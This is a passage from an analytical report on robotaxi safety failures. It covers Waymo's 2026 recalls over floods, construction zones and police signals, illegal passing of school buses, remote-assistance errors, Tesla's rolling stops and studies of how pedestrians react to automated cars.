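All the counts in this field come from people who happened to file a report. San Francisco had received almost 600 reports of driverless-car incidents of every kind by August 2023, and Nicholson and colleagues considered them a fraction of the true number. Cruise and Waymo did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly or obstructed emergency crews. The Frisc, a local news site, reports that companies withheld data from the city, citing trade secrets and rider privacy. Two members of Congress asked NHTSA to collect more data (Rep. Kevin Mullin's office, *Bay Area Lawmakers Want Cruise and Waymo To Turn Over Safety Data*, 2023). More than two years later, a judge at the California commission was still e-mailing companies and agencies to ask how the blackout had affected emergency services, according to the city's transport agency (SFMTA, 2026).

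Austin's numbers are broader but no easier to interpret. They include collisions, near misses and stalled cars, and nobody has verified them independently. The Texas Tribune reported 230 recorded issues in March, and The Austin Chronicle reported 248 after the April meeting.

Even a complete count of incidents can mislead if it isn't divided by miles driven. Suppose a fleet drives one million miles in its first year and crews file 50 reports, and in its second year it drives four million miles and crews file 100. The number of reports has doubled, but the rate has fallen from 50 to 25 per million miles. If crews had also become half as likely to report an incident, the true rate would not have changed.

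The share of encounters with emergency vehicles in which a car fails to make room would be a better measure than miles, because a car that never meets an ambulance cannot block one. It would also allow a comparison with human drivers, who double-park and freeze too. In March 2023, a ladder truck could not get past two Cruise cars on Geary Street partly because people had double-parked opposite them, and the officer noted that double parking was becoming more common. The department has no special form for human drivers, but cameras on ambulances could record encounters with both automated cars and human drivers.

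Comparing automated cars with human drivers would take a lot of data. If human drivers fail to make room for an emergency vehicle once in 1,000 encounters, a company would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its cars do better.

It would also have to include how long each blockage lasts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that human drivers block an ambulance twice as often as robotaxis but move after 10 seconds when somebody shouts at them, while a robotaxi takes three minutes to move. The robotaxis would then cause nine times as much delay as the human drivers.

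## Driving into police scenes, closed roads and floodwater

Robotaxis have also caused trouble by continuing when they should have stopped or turned away. In these cases the road ahead was empty or nearly empty, but driving on it was dangerous or forbidden. Human drivers stay out of such places because they notice tape, cones, an officer's gestures or the look of the water.

### How a free-space test treats an empty road

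A free-space test checks whether any object occupies the strip of road the car is about to drive over. If the strip is clear for at least the car's stopping distance, the car may drive on. At 60 mph (26.8 m/s), the example values from the RSS formula give a stopping distance of 114 m. The distance rules of RSS also respond only to objects, and an empty strip adds none to the car's list.

Most road closures rely on drivers obeying them, not on physical barriers. If the cones along a closed freeway lane stand 40 m apart, each gap is about eight car lengths. A collision-avoidance envelope keeps the car from touching the cones but lets it drive between them into the closed lane.

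A collision checker would brake for barrier tape across the whole road if it counted the tape as a solid object, but tape is hard to detect. Lidar beams 0.2° apart are about 10 cm apart at 30 m, so tape 7.5 cm wide can fall between two of them. Developers also want cars to drive through falling leaves and drifting plastic bags, and software that ignores light, harmless objects may ignore the tape too. Even a car that braked for the tape as an obstacle could then drive round the end of it.

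Other hazards are in the ground. A free-space test checks for objects on the road but not whether the surface will support the car.

In San Francisco in 2023, Cruise's taxis dragged downed power lines and yellow barrier tape from an emergency scene down the street, and one drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. The tape marked an area that the taxis were not allowed to enter. A downed power line is dangerous because it may be live, however far the car is from other traffic. The wet concrete was level and unoccupied, so it would have passed a free-space test.

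Koopman and Widen (2024) use these cases in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* to argue that the industry's definitions of safety are too narrow. In their reading, even ISO 21448, the standard on functional insufficiencies, assumes that losses come mainly from crashes. They also criticise using the operational design domain to limit what a safety claim covers. A pilot can decide not to fly into a storm, but a driverless car has nobody to make that decision, so the system itself must stay within its limits. It also needs a safe response when conditions change suddenly.

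### An arrest in Los Angeles

At about 3:40 a.m. on November 28, 2025, a Waymo taxi carrying a passenger drove through a police scene at First Street and Broadway in Los Angeles, where officers were arresting a suspect at gunpoint after chasing a stolen car. Waymo told ABC7 that police vehicles had blocked one street and that the taxi had turned into an area they had not blocked, where other cars were driving (*Waymo self-driving taxi takes passenger through active police scene in downtown LA*, 2025). It said the taxi was near the scene for "no more than 15 seconds". According to Newser, the suspect was lying on the ground and looked up as the taxi slowly drove past.

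A distance check would have shown a clear lane and a safe gap to every officer and vehicle. To stay away, the software needed to recognise that police with drawn guns make the whole area dangerous, including lanes they have not closed yet.

The case is weaker evidence against Waymo than it appears in the video. The police said that they had not yet fully stopped traffic at the junction and that the taxi did not affect their tactics. Human drivers were going the same way. But the case shows how little time anyone has to warn a company. Although the police have a 24-hour hotline to Waymo, officers can hardly use it while aiming at a suspect.

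### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo filed four recalls in 2026 for cars that drove on when they should have stopped or stayed out. Waymo owns the cars, so it carried out the recalls by updating their software or limiting where they could drive. The figures for floods and construction zones come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Rivers (2026) reported the two November recalls, which cover the entire driverless fleet, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

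| NHTSA number | Filed | Defect | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26E026 | May | On faster roads, the car may slow down but not stop for a flooded lane | 3,791 | Weather limits and map changes from April 20; final remedy still in development when Waymo filed |
| 26E035 | June | The car may enter a freeway construction zone and drive through it at speed | 3,871 | New software, June 16 to 29 |
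| 26E086 | November 19 | The car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it | 4,488 | No driverless freeway trips; final remedy in development |
| 26E087 | November 19 | The car may set off again although an officer has signalled it to stop | 4,488 | New software, mid-September to November 6 |

### A stop signal that lapsed

The recall over hand signals follows a crash on May 8, 2026, at a junction where police were directing traffic. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the filing, the taxi recognised an officer's signal to stop and stopped at the line. Cross traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction looked clear, the taxi set off without a signal to go and collided with a vehicle that, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, came out from behind a large obstruction.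 Waymo found that the software had not kept applying the officer's order while the officer was out of view.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a report from Austin that month that closely matches this description. If it is the same crash, the taxi was travelling at 8 mph and nobody reported an injury.

The distance check might have helped here, because the crash involved two vehicles. The RSS rule for blind corners requires a car to allow for hidden road users, but how much depends on who has priority. At that junction, the officer, not the traffic lights and signs, decided who had priority. A checker that applied the ordinary priority rules could have concluded that any hidden car would have to give way.

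The software's error resembles the one in the Cruise dragging, when the software lost track of a person it had already detected. Developers can fix it with a rule that a stop signal stays in force until the officer signals the car to go. The rule needs an exception for when the officer walks off and the traffic lights resume, because a car still waiting for a signal would block the junction. The software also has to work out whom a gesture is meant for and whether the person has authority over traffic, since people on a pavement wave for many reasons.

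### Freeway construction zones

According to the construction-zone filing, one Waymo car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix into construction zones on the road authority's schedule. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to help its cars notice closures. The filing also describes a different failure on May 18, when seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

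Waymo wrote that its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second error matters more for an envelope, because the envelope itself could steer the car into the closed lane. The filing does not name the other hazards, but slow or merging traffic is an obvious candidate. A closed lane has no such traffic, so a program that ranks lanes by their distance from other vehicles would prefer it.

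Once inside a construction zone, the car drives under the wrong assumptions. Developers can reasonably assume that nobody will step out from behind a parked lorry on an open freeway, but construction workers do so all night. A car that needs 114 m to stop from 60 mph cannot stop in time for somebody who appears 40 m ahead. In *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade, who rode through a construction zone in May, told CBS News that the taxi sped up despite construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance.

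Waymo paused its freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. Its new software recognized construction zones better and ranked them higher among freeway hazards. The car also slowed down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, which gave it more time to correct a mistake. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. Freeway rides resumed on June 25.

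Between October 1 and November 6, according to Tiền Phong, another eight Waymo cars misjudged lanes that cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles had closed. On November 6, Waymo tightened the limits on where its cars could drive, to keep them away from closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. California's DMV then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that these incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

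The filings list 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18 and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The rate per mile may have fallen more than these counts suggest, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and by autumn it had a larger fleet and had added freeway service in Miami and Austin. Waymo has not published freeway mileage for the two periods.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. This is limited reassurance, because eleven entries without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate as high as about one in four entries.

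### The traffic break on Interstate 280

On November 6, the day Waymo tightened its limits, a driverless Waymo tried to pass a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280 near San Francisco. In a traffic break, highway patrol cars weave across the lanes at reduced speed to hold back traffic while crews work on the road ahead. The officers were holding traffic so that debris could be removed from the road, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. They steered their cars into the Waymo's path, and it then stayed back with the other traffic.

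Accounts differ on how the Waymo tried to pass the police blockade. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* describes the car trying to speed past in the left lane while workers stood on the freeway ahead. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes it edging towards an opening and hesitating. The attempt was dangerous in both accounts, because the debris and the crew were beyond the gap.

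A distance check treats a patrol car like any other vehicle. On a four-lane road, two weaving patrol cars leave two lanes open at any moment, and an envelope would let the Waymo use either one as long as it kept its distance. To stay back, the software had to infer from the flashing lights, the weaving and the queue behind, taken together, that the patrol was blocking the whole road.

The officers succeeded by enforcing the prohibition with a physical obstacle. Once a patrol car filled the gap, even a simple distance rule required the Waymo to brake. Road authorities could similarly replace cones with solid barriers at long construction sites, but a patrol that has to clear debris in a few minutes has no time to install them.

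### Floodwater

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo taxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to a filing, it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) reports that the water swept the taxi into a creek in San Antonio.

The sensors had done their part, and the mistake was in what the software did with the result. A free-space test would not have helped, because still water is flat and has nothing standing on it. The software had to estimate the water's depth. In principle a car can do that with a detailed map of road heights, since the surface of still water is level:

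$$\text{depth}(x) = h_{\text{edge}} - h(x),$$

where $h_{\text{edge}}$ is the height of the road at the water's edge and $h(x)$ its height at a point further on. On a 3% downward slope, the water is 42 cm deep 14 m past the edge. A car weighing 2,200 kg, with a floor of 8 m² that sits 15 cm above the road, begins to float at about that depth. Flowing water can push it off the road sooner. The estimate also fails if the flood has washed away part of the road, and the map cannot show that.

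A car could treat every flooded lane as a wall. At 40 mph, using the same RSS values as before, it would have to recognise the water from 56 m away. But then it would also stop for puddles. In San Francisco on November 18, a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manhole covers on Oak Street and blocked one of the only passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Another stood disabled at a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*). Both the San Antonio taxi, which drove on when it should have stopped, and the Oak Street taxi, which stopped and obstructed traffic, would have satisfied a distance rule.

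Waymo responded to the April incident on the same day with an interim remedy, using weather limits and map changes to avoid operating in conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA's reply to the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required Waymo to amend its filing to describe the final remedy.

A month later, on May 20, a storm in Atlanta tested the interim remedy. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), got stuck in water three times in one ride, and a 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. The taxi first tried to pull over for safety, but this fallback maneuver took it into a flooded church car park, and remote staff had to reverse it out. It then entered a flooded road at normal speed and stopped for 5 to 10 minutes before getting out by itself. Under a bridge, other cars were getting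 through in the left lane, but the taxi chose the right lane, where the water was deeper, and remote staff had to back it out again.

A human driver would have followed the other cars, since their progress showed where the water was shallow. A distance check treats those cars only as obstacles, so it detects more room in the lane they avoid.

Another Waymo, with nobody inside, got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta that day. Waymo said that this car "encountered a flooded road and stopped" (quoted in Quartz, 2026), which does not make clear whether it stopped before or after entering the water.

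### What excluding roads and areas can cover

Waymo usually responded to these incidents first by restricting where its cars could drive. A company can mark a closed ramp on the map, keep its cars off certain roads in heavy rain, or withdraw them from a city. A simple checker can enforce these restrictions by comparing the car's position with a list, so the car doesn't have to recognize tape, cones or water. This works as long as the list is accurate when the car arrives.

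Let $T$ be the time from the start of a closure until the new map reaches the cars, $D$ the length of the closure, and $\lambda$ the number of robotaxis that reach the place per hour. The number that arrive before the map changes is

$$N = \lambda \cdot \min(T, D).$$

The next table uses invented times and 12 robotaxis per hour.

| Event | Length | Map changes after | Share of the closure on the map | Robotaxis that arrive too early |
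|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight roadworks, announced in advance | 8 hours | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Burst water main | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 92% | 6 |
| Armed arrest | 20 minutes | 15 minutes | 25% | 3 |
| Traffic break | 8 minutes | 15 minutes | 0% | 1 or 2 |

The map covers the burst water main for 92% of its duration, but six cars still drive up to it without warning. Measuring maps by the share of time covered therefore makes them look better than they are. It is better to count the cars that arrive during the gap, when the scene is also most confused.

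The first car to reach a hazard could warn the others, but only if its software or the remote staff recognise the hazard. On May 18, seven cars drove into Bay Area construction lanes. The filing gives no times, so it is unclear whether the cars arrived almost together or any warning from the first came too late for the rest.

Exclusion also failed for planned closures, where it should work perfectly. Six cars drove into planned construction zones in Phoenix. The recall remedy included better identification of planned zones, which suggests that some closures were missing from Waymo's maps or reached its cars too late. This part of the problem is fixable if road authorities publish accurate closure times and companies load them promptly.

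When a road closes suddenly, someone on the scene has to notify the company operating the vehicles. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, the state's two-minute limit for clearing an area starts only when an official sends an electronic request, and officials must first find time to send it. On Interstate 280, the highway patrol said it had not been in contact with Waymo. To warn the company, officers would have had to report a routine job that was probably over within minutes.

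A company can cover the first minutes of a closure by excluding far more than the closed road. Waymo's freeway ban does this by keeping its driverless cars off freeways entirely. Three days after the narrower limits of November 6, three cars drove into the closure near Burlingame. The ban greatly inconveniences passengers who want to cross the Bay Area, and it doesn't address police scenes on other streets. Those scenes can occur on any street, and excluding every street would end the service.

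Suspending service over a wide area is less disruptive for storms than for hazards that appear without warning, because storms can be forecast. In May, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston over flood risk, having stopped in San Antonio in late April, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. In San Francisco on November 18, it paused service at around 11 a.m., after cars had got stuck. The following Monday it paused at 4 a.m., before the next storms arrived and after several days of talks with the city's mayor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

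Forecasts also miss some floods. Atlanta's streets flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood advisory, and Waymo uses those advisories as one signal for when to restrict its cars. Other floods aren't caused by weather. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Waymo how a car would respond to water from a broken main, and Waymo did not answer.

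## Passing school buses, rolling through stop signs and breaking unwritten customs

The road beside a stopped school bus is usually dry and clear, but drivers must not use it. American school buses stop in the traffic lane, and children may have to cross the street to reach them or to get home. The bus driver switches on flashing red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign on the side of the bus. Texas law requires drivers who approach these signals to stop and stay stopped. Many buses also have a crossing control arm, a gate at the front bumper that makes children walk far enough ahead for the bus driver to see them. Koopman and Widen list a real incident in which a vehicle with driving automation switched on hit and injured a child getting off a school bus.

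A collision-avoidance envelope permits most illegal passes of school buses. The RSS rule for blind corners would slow the car, because a child could step out from in front of the bus. But at 10 mph, with the example values used earlier, a car can stop in 7 m, so the rule still lets the car pass slowly. The law forbids even a slow pass, so that a child doesn't have to judge whether an approaching car will stop.

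### Violations in Atlanta and Austin

The federal investigation began with a case in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a driverless Waymo approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, passing the crossing control arm near students who were getting off, turned left across the bus's path, and drove down its entire left side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened its investigation on October 17, after a media report. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it highly likely that similar cases had already happened.

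The school district in Austin, Texas, had a longer record, because its buses carry cameras that film passing cars. In a 2025 letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, the district's lawyers counted 19 violations between the start of the school year and November 20, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a Waymo car drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car and while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

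Waymo told CBS News that its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country and did better than human drivers. It said Austin's human drivers had committed more than 10,000 violations a year. Over a school year of 36 weeks, that is about 280 a week, compared with Waymo's 1.5. Waymo's cars beat the average driver only if they made up more than about 0.5% of the traffic that met stopped buses in Austin. They may have, but the public figures do not show whether they did. NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus, and the answer would help settle the question.

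### The courtesy rule behind the recall

Waymo explained the cause in its December 10 recall of 3,067 vehicles, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car was stopping or waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

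The courtesy rule predated the software release of August 20, 2025, to which Waymo traced the violations. That release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do, and as a result the software wrongly classified cars as being in the way. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and its engineers noticed in October that cars were passing school buses more often. Between November 5 and 17, it updated every affected car so that making way for other vehicles no longer took precedence over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on.

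This was another functional insufficiency. Waymo had two reasonable rules that could conflict, and the software ranked them wrongly. A change to the prediction software, which contained neither rule, exposed the conflict.

In the filing, Waymo conceded that passing a stopped bus may raise the risk of a collision compared with staying put. But it said that no collisions had occurred and that the sensors for avoiding them remained fully functional during the passes. That is a fair point about how likely a child was to be hit, but it also means that the cars repeatedly broke the law while their collision avoidance was working.

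The August release may not explain every violation. According to Education Week (2026), Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations by Waymo cars since May 2025. If the first was in May, it happened about three months before the release.

### Violations after the fix

The district complained that five of the 19 Austin violations came after Waymo assured it in a November 5 letter that the updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the update, because Waymo did not finish installing it on every car until November 17. Later violations are stronger evidence. By late January, CBS News put the Austin total at two dozen or more, including at least four since the update. That is roughly five more than the earlier 19, in nine weeks. If three of those weeks were school holidays, the rate fell by only about half, from 1.5 to about 0.8 per school week.

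The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, opened its own inquiry into the Austin cases on January 23, 2026. Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not completely fixed the problem, and expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Another Waymo passed a stopped Austin bus on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026).

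On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the remedy in an earlier recall was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the date Waymo said it had finished the software update, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The total number of incidents is confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny based on the filing.

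Austin's published figures up to January cannot account for that majority. Fourteen of the two dozen violations predate Waymo's letter, so at most ten or so could have followed the update. NHTSA must know of many later incidents or have counted differently. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, but a citation requires somebody to record and report the pass, so a count from the cars' own logs would be stronger evidence.

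### The wrong answer of January 12, 2026

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one violation after the update. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, a westbound bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The street has two lanes in each direction and no median. An empty Waymo heading east in the left lane was the first vehicle to stop.

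Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the Waymo waited, a fourth car passed in the lane to its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed in all, five of them driven by people, and none crashed.

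The cause differs from the one in the recall, though the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The Waymo stayed stopped until it got an answer, so the update may have worked as designed even though the car broke the law.

At least one full lane separated the Waymo from the bus throughout, far more than the sideways gap that RSS requires.

### Remote assistance as a safeguard

In the doer-and-checker design, the checker can only make the car more cautious. An agent who tells the car to stop also makes it more cautious, and a mistake usually causes a delay. On January 12, the agent's answer removed a precaution the software had already taken. An answer that can do this has to be as reliable as the check it overrides.

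Waymo's *Advice, not control* describes the agents' answers as advice that the car can use or reject. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, questioned in 2026 gave him similar assurances. In his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), Markey's staff doubt these assurances because of the Austin case. A car can reject a bad answer only if it has better information than the agent, and it usually asks for help because it lacks that information.

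But the car could still weigh the answer against its own estimate. Let $p$ be the software's probability, before it asks, that the bus signals are on, and let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that an agent answers wrongly either way. After a "No", the probability that the signals are on is

$$P = \frac{p\,\varepsilon}{p\,\varepsilon + (1-p)(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

The table assumes, for illustration, that agents get 2% of such questions wrong.

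| Software's estimate before asking | Chance that the signals are on after a "No" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 99% | 67% |

If the software had already assigned a high probability to an active school bus, the car should not have passed on a single "No". The NTSB has not published that probability. Waymo could ask a second agent before accepting a "No", since a wrong "Yes" only makes the car wait until the bus leaves. Two agents who each err 2% of the time would cut the 16% in the table to about 0.4%, but only if their errors are independent, and agents looking at the same poor picture may make the same mistake.

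The agent also had a larger role than Waymo's description of its staff implies. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo said that only its Event Response Team, a US group that handles crashes and other incidents, could move a stopped vehicle. The agent in Novi did not move the Waymo directly, but one word from the agent caused it to move.

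### What Markey's inquiry found

Markey's staff found that remote assistants at most companies never steer the cars, although Tesla's can drive one remotely at up to 10 mph. They noted that no federal standard governs this work. All seven companies declined to say how often their cars need help, and without that number outsiders can't estimate how many wrong answers the cars receive. As an example with invented numbers, if Waymo's cars met 3,000 stopped school buses a week, asked remote assistants about one in ten, and got wrong answers 1% of the time, they would receive three wrong answers a week.

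Half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driver's license but not an American one. Waymo was the only company with agents abroad. Markey's staff also compared latency, the delay on the connection between car and agent.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case given |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, agents in the United States | 150 ms | |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | |
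| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | |
| Zoox | | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | not disclosed | not disclosed |

Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for remote advice. The agent's thinking time usually matters more than the connection delay. While an agent looks at a picture for three seconds, a child running at 3 m/s can cover 9 m, and a 250 ms connection delay adds less than a metre. However fast the connection is, the car itself has to check that nobody has moved into its path.

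Markey's staff asked whether the agent in the Austin case lacked an American license or saw outdated information, but neither explanation fits well. According to the NTSB, the agent was in Michigan, where Waymo's delay is the shorter one, and the stop arms were out the whole time, so an older image would have shown them too. A badly framed question, an unclear image or haste would explain the error better, and rules about where agents work would prevent none of these. A company could test for such errors by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the agents' work and publishing the error rate for each type of question.

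Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance but conceded that it may be an important redundancy. A crash in Santa Monica that January supports the concession. After a Waymo hit a child, who reported minor injuries, an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the curb (NTSB, 2026). That work requires judgment and allows time for it. Remote assistance is a weaker safeguard when a single quick answer lets the car proceed, or when a whole fleet needs answers at once, as in San Francisco's 2025 power cut.

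### Rolling through stop signs by design

Waymo did not intend its cars to pass school buses, but Tesla deliberately programmed its cars to roll through some stop signs. Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system that the driver had to supervise, could do so at up to 5.6 mph. The company recalled nearly 54,000 cars in February 2022 and disabled the feature.

Tesla's rolling-stop feature let cars skip the legally required full stop when the road was clear. According to Tesla's recall filing, the junction had to have stop signs on every approach and speed limits of 30 mph or less, visibility had to be good enough, and the software must not have detected any moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said there had been no safety issue because the car continued only if the way was clear.

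That reasoning depends on the car detecting everybody. At 5.6 mph, a car with the example RSS values needs 3.6 m to stop, so it could not stop in time for a child who stepped out from behind a hedge 2 m ahead. A car already stopped at the line could stay there. Stopping also gives the sensors more time to detect anyone they missed on the approach.

One could still defend rolling stops on safety grounds, because they can prevent rear-end collisions. Many human drivers roll through stop signs and expect the car ahead to do the same. Suppose such a driver follows 2 m behind at 5.6 mph and looks left for cross traffic. If the car ahead stops instantly, the follower hits it in 0.8 seconds, before most people could react.

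Other drivers sometimes hit automated cars from behind. In 2015, a Google test car slowed for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, its safety driver braked, and another car ran into the back of it. In 2017, Favarò and colleagues examined 26 crash reports from California's tests and found that rear-end collisions were the most common type. Their finding does not show that full stops at stop signs caused these collisions, or that rolling through would have prevented them.

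Even if rolling through stop signs does reduce rear-end crashes, its overall safety also depends on how often it leads to collisions with pedestrians. Suppose that full stops lead to ten light rear-end bumps per million stops and that rolling reduces this to four. If hitting a pedestrian counts as much as 50 bumps, rolling is worse once it adds more than 0.12 pedestrian collisions per million stops. Nobody could know beforehand whether a new system would exceed that rate, because measuring such a rare event takes hundreds of millions of stops.

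The legal objection to rolling through stop signs would hold even if rolling reduced total harm. The driver who follows too closely is normally at fault for a rear-end crash, while a pedestrian crossing at a stop sign may have done nothing wrong. Rolling therefore moves risk from careless drivers to careful pedestrians. Koopman and Widen include both this kind of risk transfer and negligence among the reasons a car that is safer than a human driver on average may still not be acceptably safe. In many American states, breaking a traffic safety law counts as negligence in itself if it causes the kind of injury the law is meant to prevent. A company could not answer an injured pedestrian's claim by showing that its software had prevented minor rear-end crashes for other people.

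Koopman and Widen explain that NHTSA ties a safety defect to a specific behavior or design fault and has not historically weighed it against a vehicle's overall safety record. Instead of rolling through stop signs, a company worried about rear-end crashes can stay within the law by having its vehicles brake earlier and more gently before a full stop, so that the driver behind has time to notice.

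### Customs that no law requires

Drivers also follow unwritten customs, and a car that obeys every written rule may get stuck. The New York Times reported in 2015 that a Google test car had been unable to get through a four-way stop in 2009. It waited for the other cars to stop completely, but their drivers kept inching forward to go next.

Merging shows why the distance rules cannot settle this. With the example values, RSS requires 69 m between two cars travelling at 60 mph. A car joining a freeway lane needs that much space in front and behind, plus about 5 m for itself, or 143 m in all. In busy traffic, cars following 1.5 seconds apart leave gaps of 40 m. The merging car has to wait until somebody makes room or, as human drivers routinely do, enter a gap smaller than the formula allows and rely on the driver behind to ease off.

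No formula covers a wave from another driver, either. The wave means that one driver intends to wait, but it has no legal force and does not guarantee that the next lane is clear. If a driver in the near lane waves a car through a left turn, a driver in the far lane may still hit it. An automated car can use the wave to predict what the driver who waved will do, but should check everybody else as usual.

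Braking without cause is often legal but can still cause a crash. Suppose two cars are traveling at 30 mph, one second (13.4 m) apart, and the rear driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 8 m/s². If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² for a plastic bag, the rear driver would need a 20 m gap to avoid a crash, so the cars collide. If the front car brakes at 4 m/s², the rear car stops about 4.5 m behind it. Under RSS the rear driver is responsible in both cases, but NHTSA treated hard braking as a possible defect when it opened its 2022 investigation of Cruise.

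A car creeping towards people in a crosswalk satisfies an envelope because it is moving slowly. At 2 mph, a car with the example values can stop in 1.5 m, so it may edge to within about 2 m of a person. The person may hurry, stumble or step back into another lane. Creeping can also breach the duty of care in California's vehicle code, a concern Koopman raised about Cruise's taxi.

### How people respond to automated cars

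Rothenbücher and colleagues at Stanford University studied these reactions in *Ghost Driver* (2016). They hid a driver in a car-seat costume and sent the apparently empty car through a crosswalk and a roundabout, where 67 people encountered it. Pedestrians noticed that the car seemed to have no driver and mostly managed without trouble, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. The study was small and had no comparison with an ordinary car, but it suggests that a car's movement matters more to pedestrians than eye contact with a driver.

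*Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (Rodríguez Palmeiro et al., 2018) compared how pedestrians respond to ordinary cars and cars that appear to drive themselves. On a closed road, 24 people judged when they would still cross in front of an approaching car. In some trials the person in the driver's seat read a newspaper or the car carried a "self-driving" sign, while somebody else steered with a joystick from the passenger seat. The smallest gap that people accepted and the stress they reported did not differ significantly between the automated-looking car and the ordinary one, but an experiment with 24 participants could have missed a modest difference.

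Drivers may take more advantage of automated cars. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni and colleagues, 2022) describes a field test in which 18 drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of a car they believed to be automated than in front of a human-driven one, and cut in more closely after overtaking it. This sample was also small, and the drivers met the car on a test route, not in daily traffic.

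Adam Millard-Ball, a transport researcher, predicted such behavior in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), which treats crossing the street as a game of chicken. Most pedestrians now wait for a gap because the driver may be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop. If they know that a car will always stop, they can step out whenever they like, and the cars in a busy city centre may hardly move. The argument is persuasive for places with many pedestrians and many automated cars. The experiments don't test it, because people need repeated experience with such cars before they can rely on them.

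### More assertive driving

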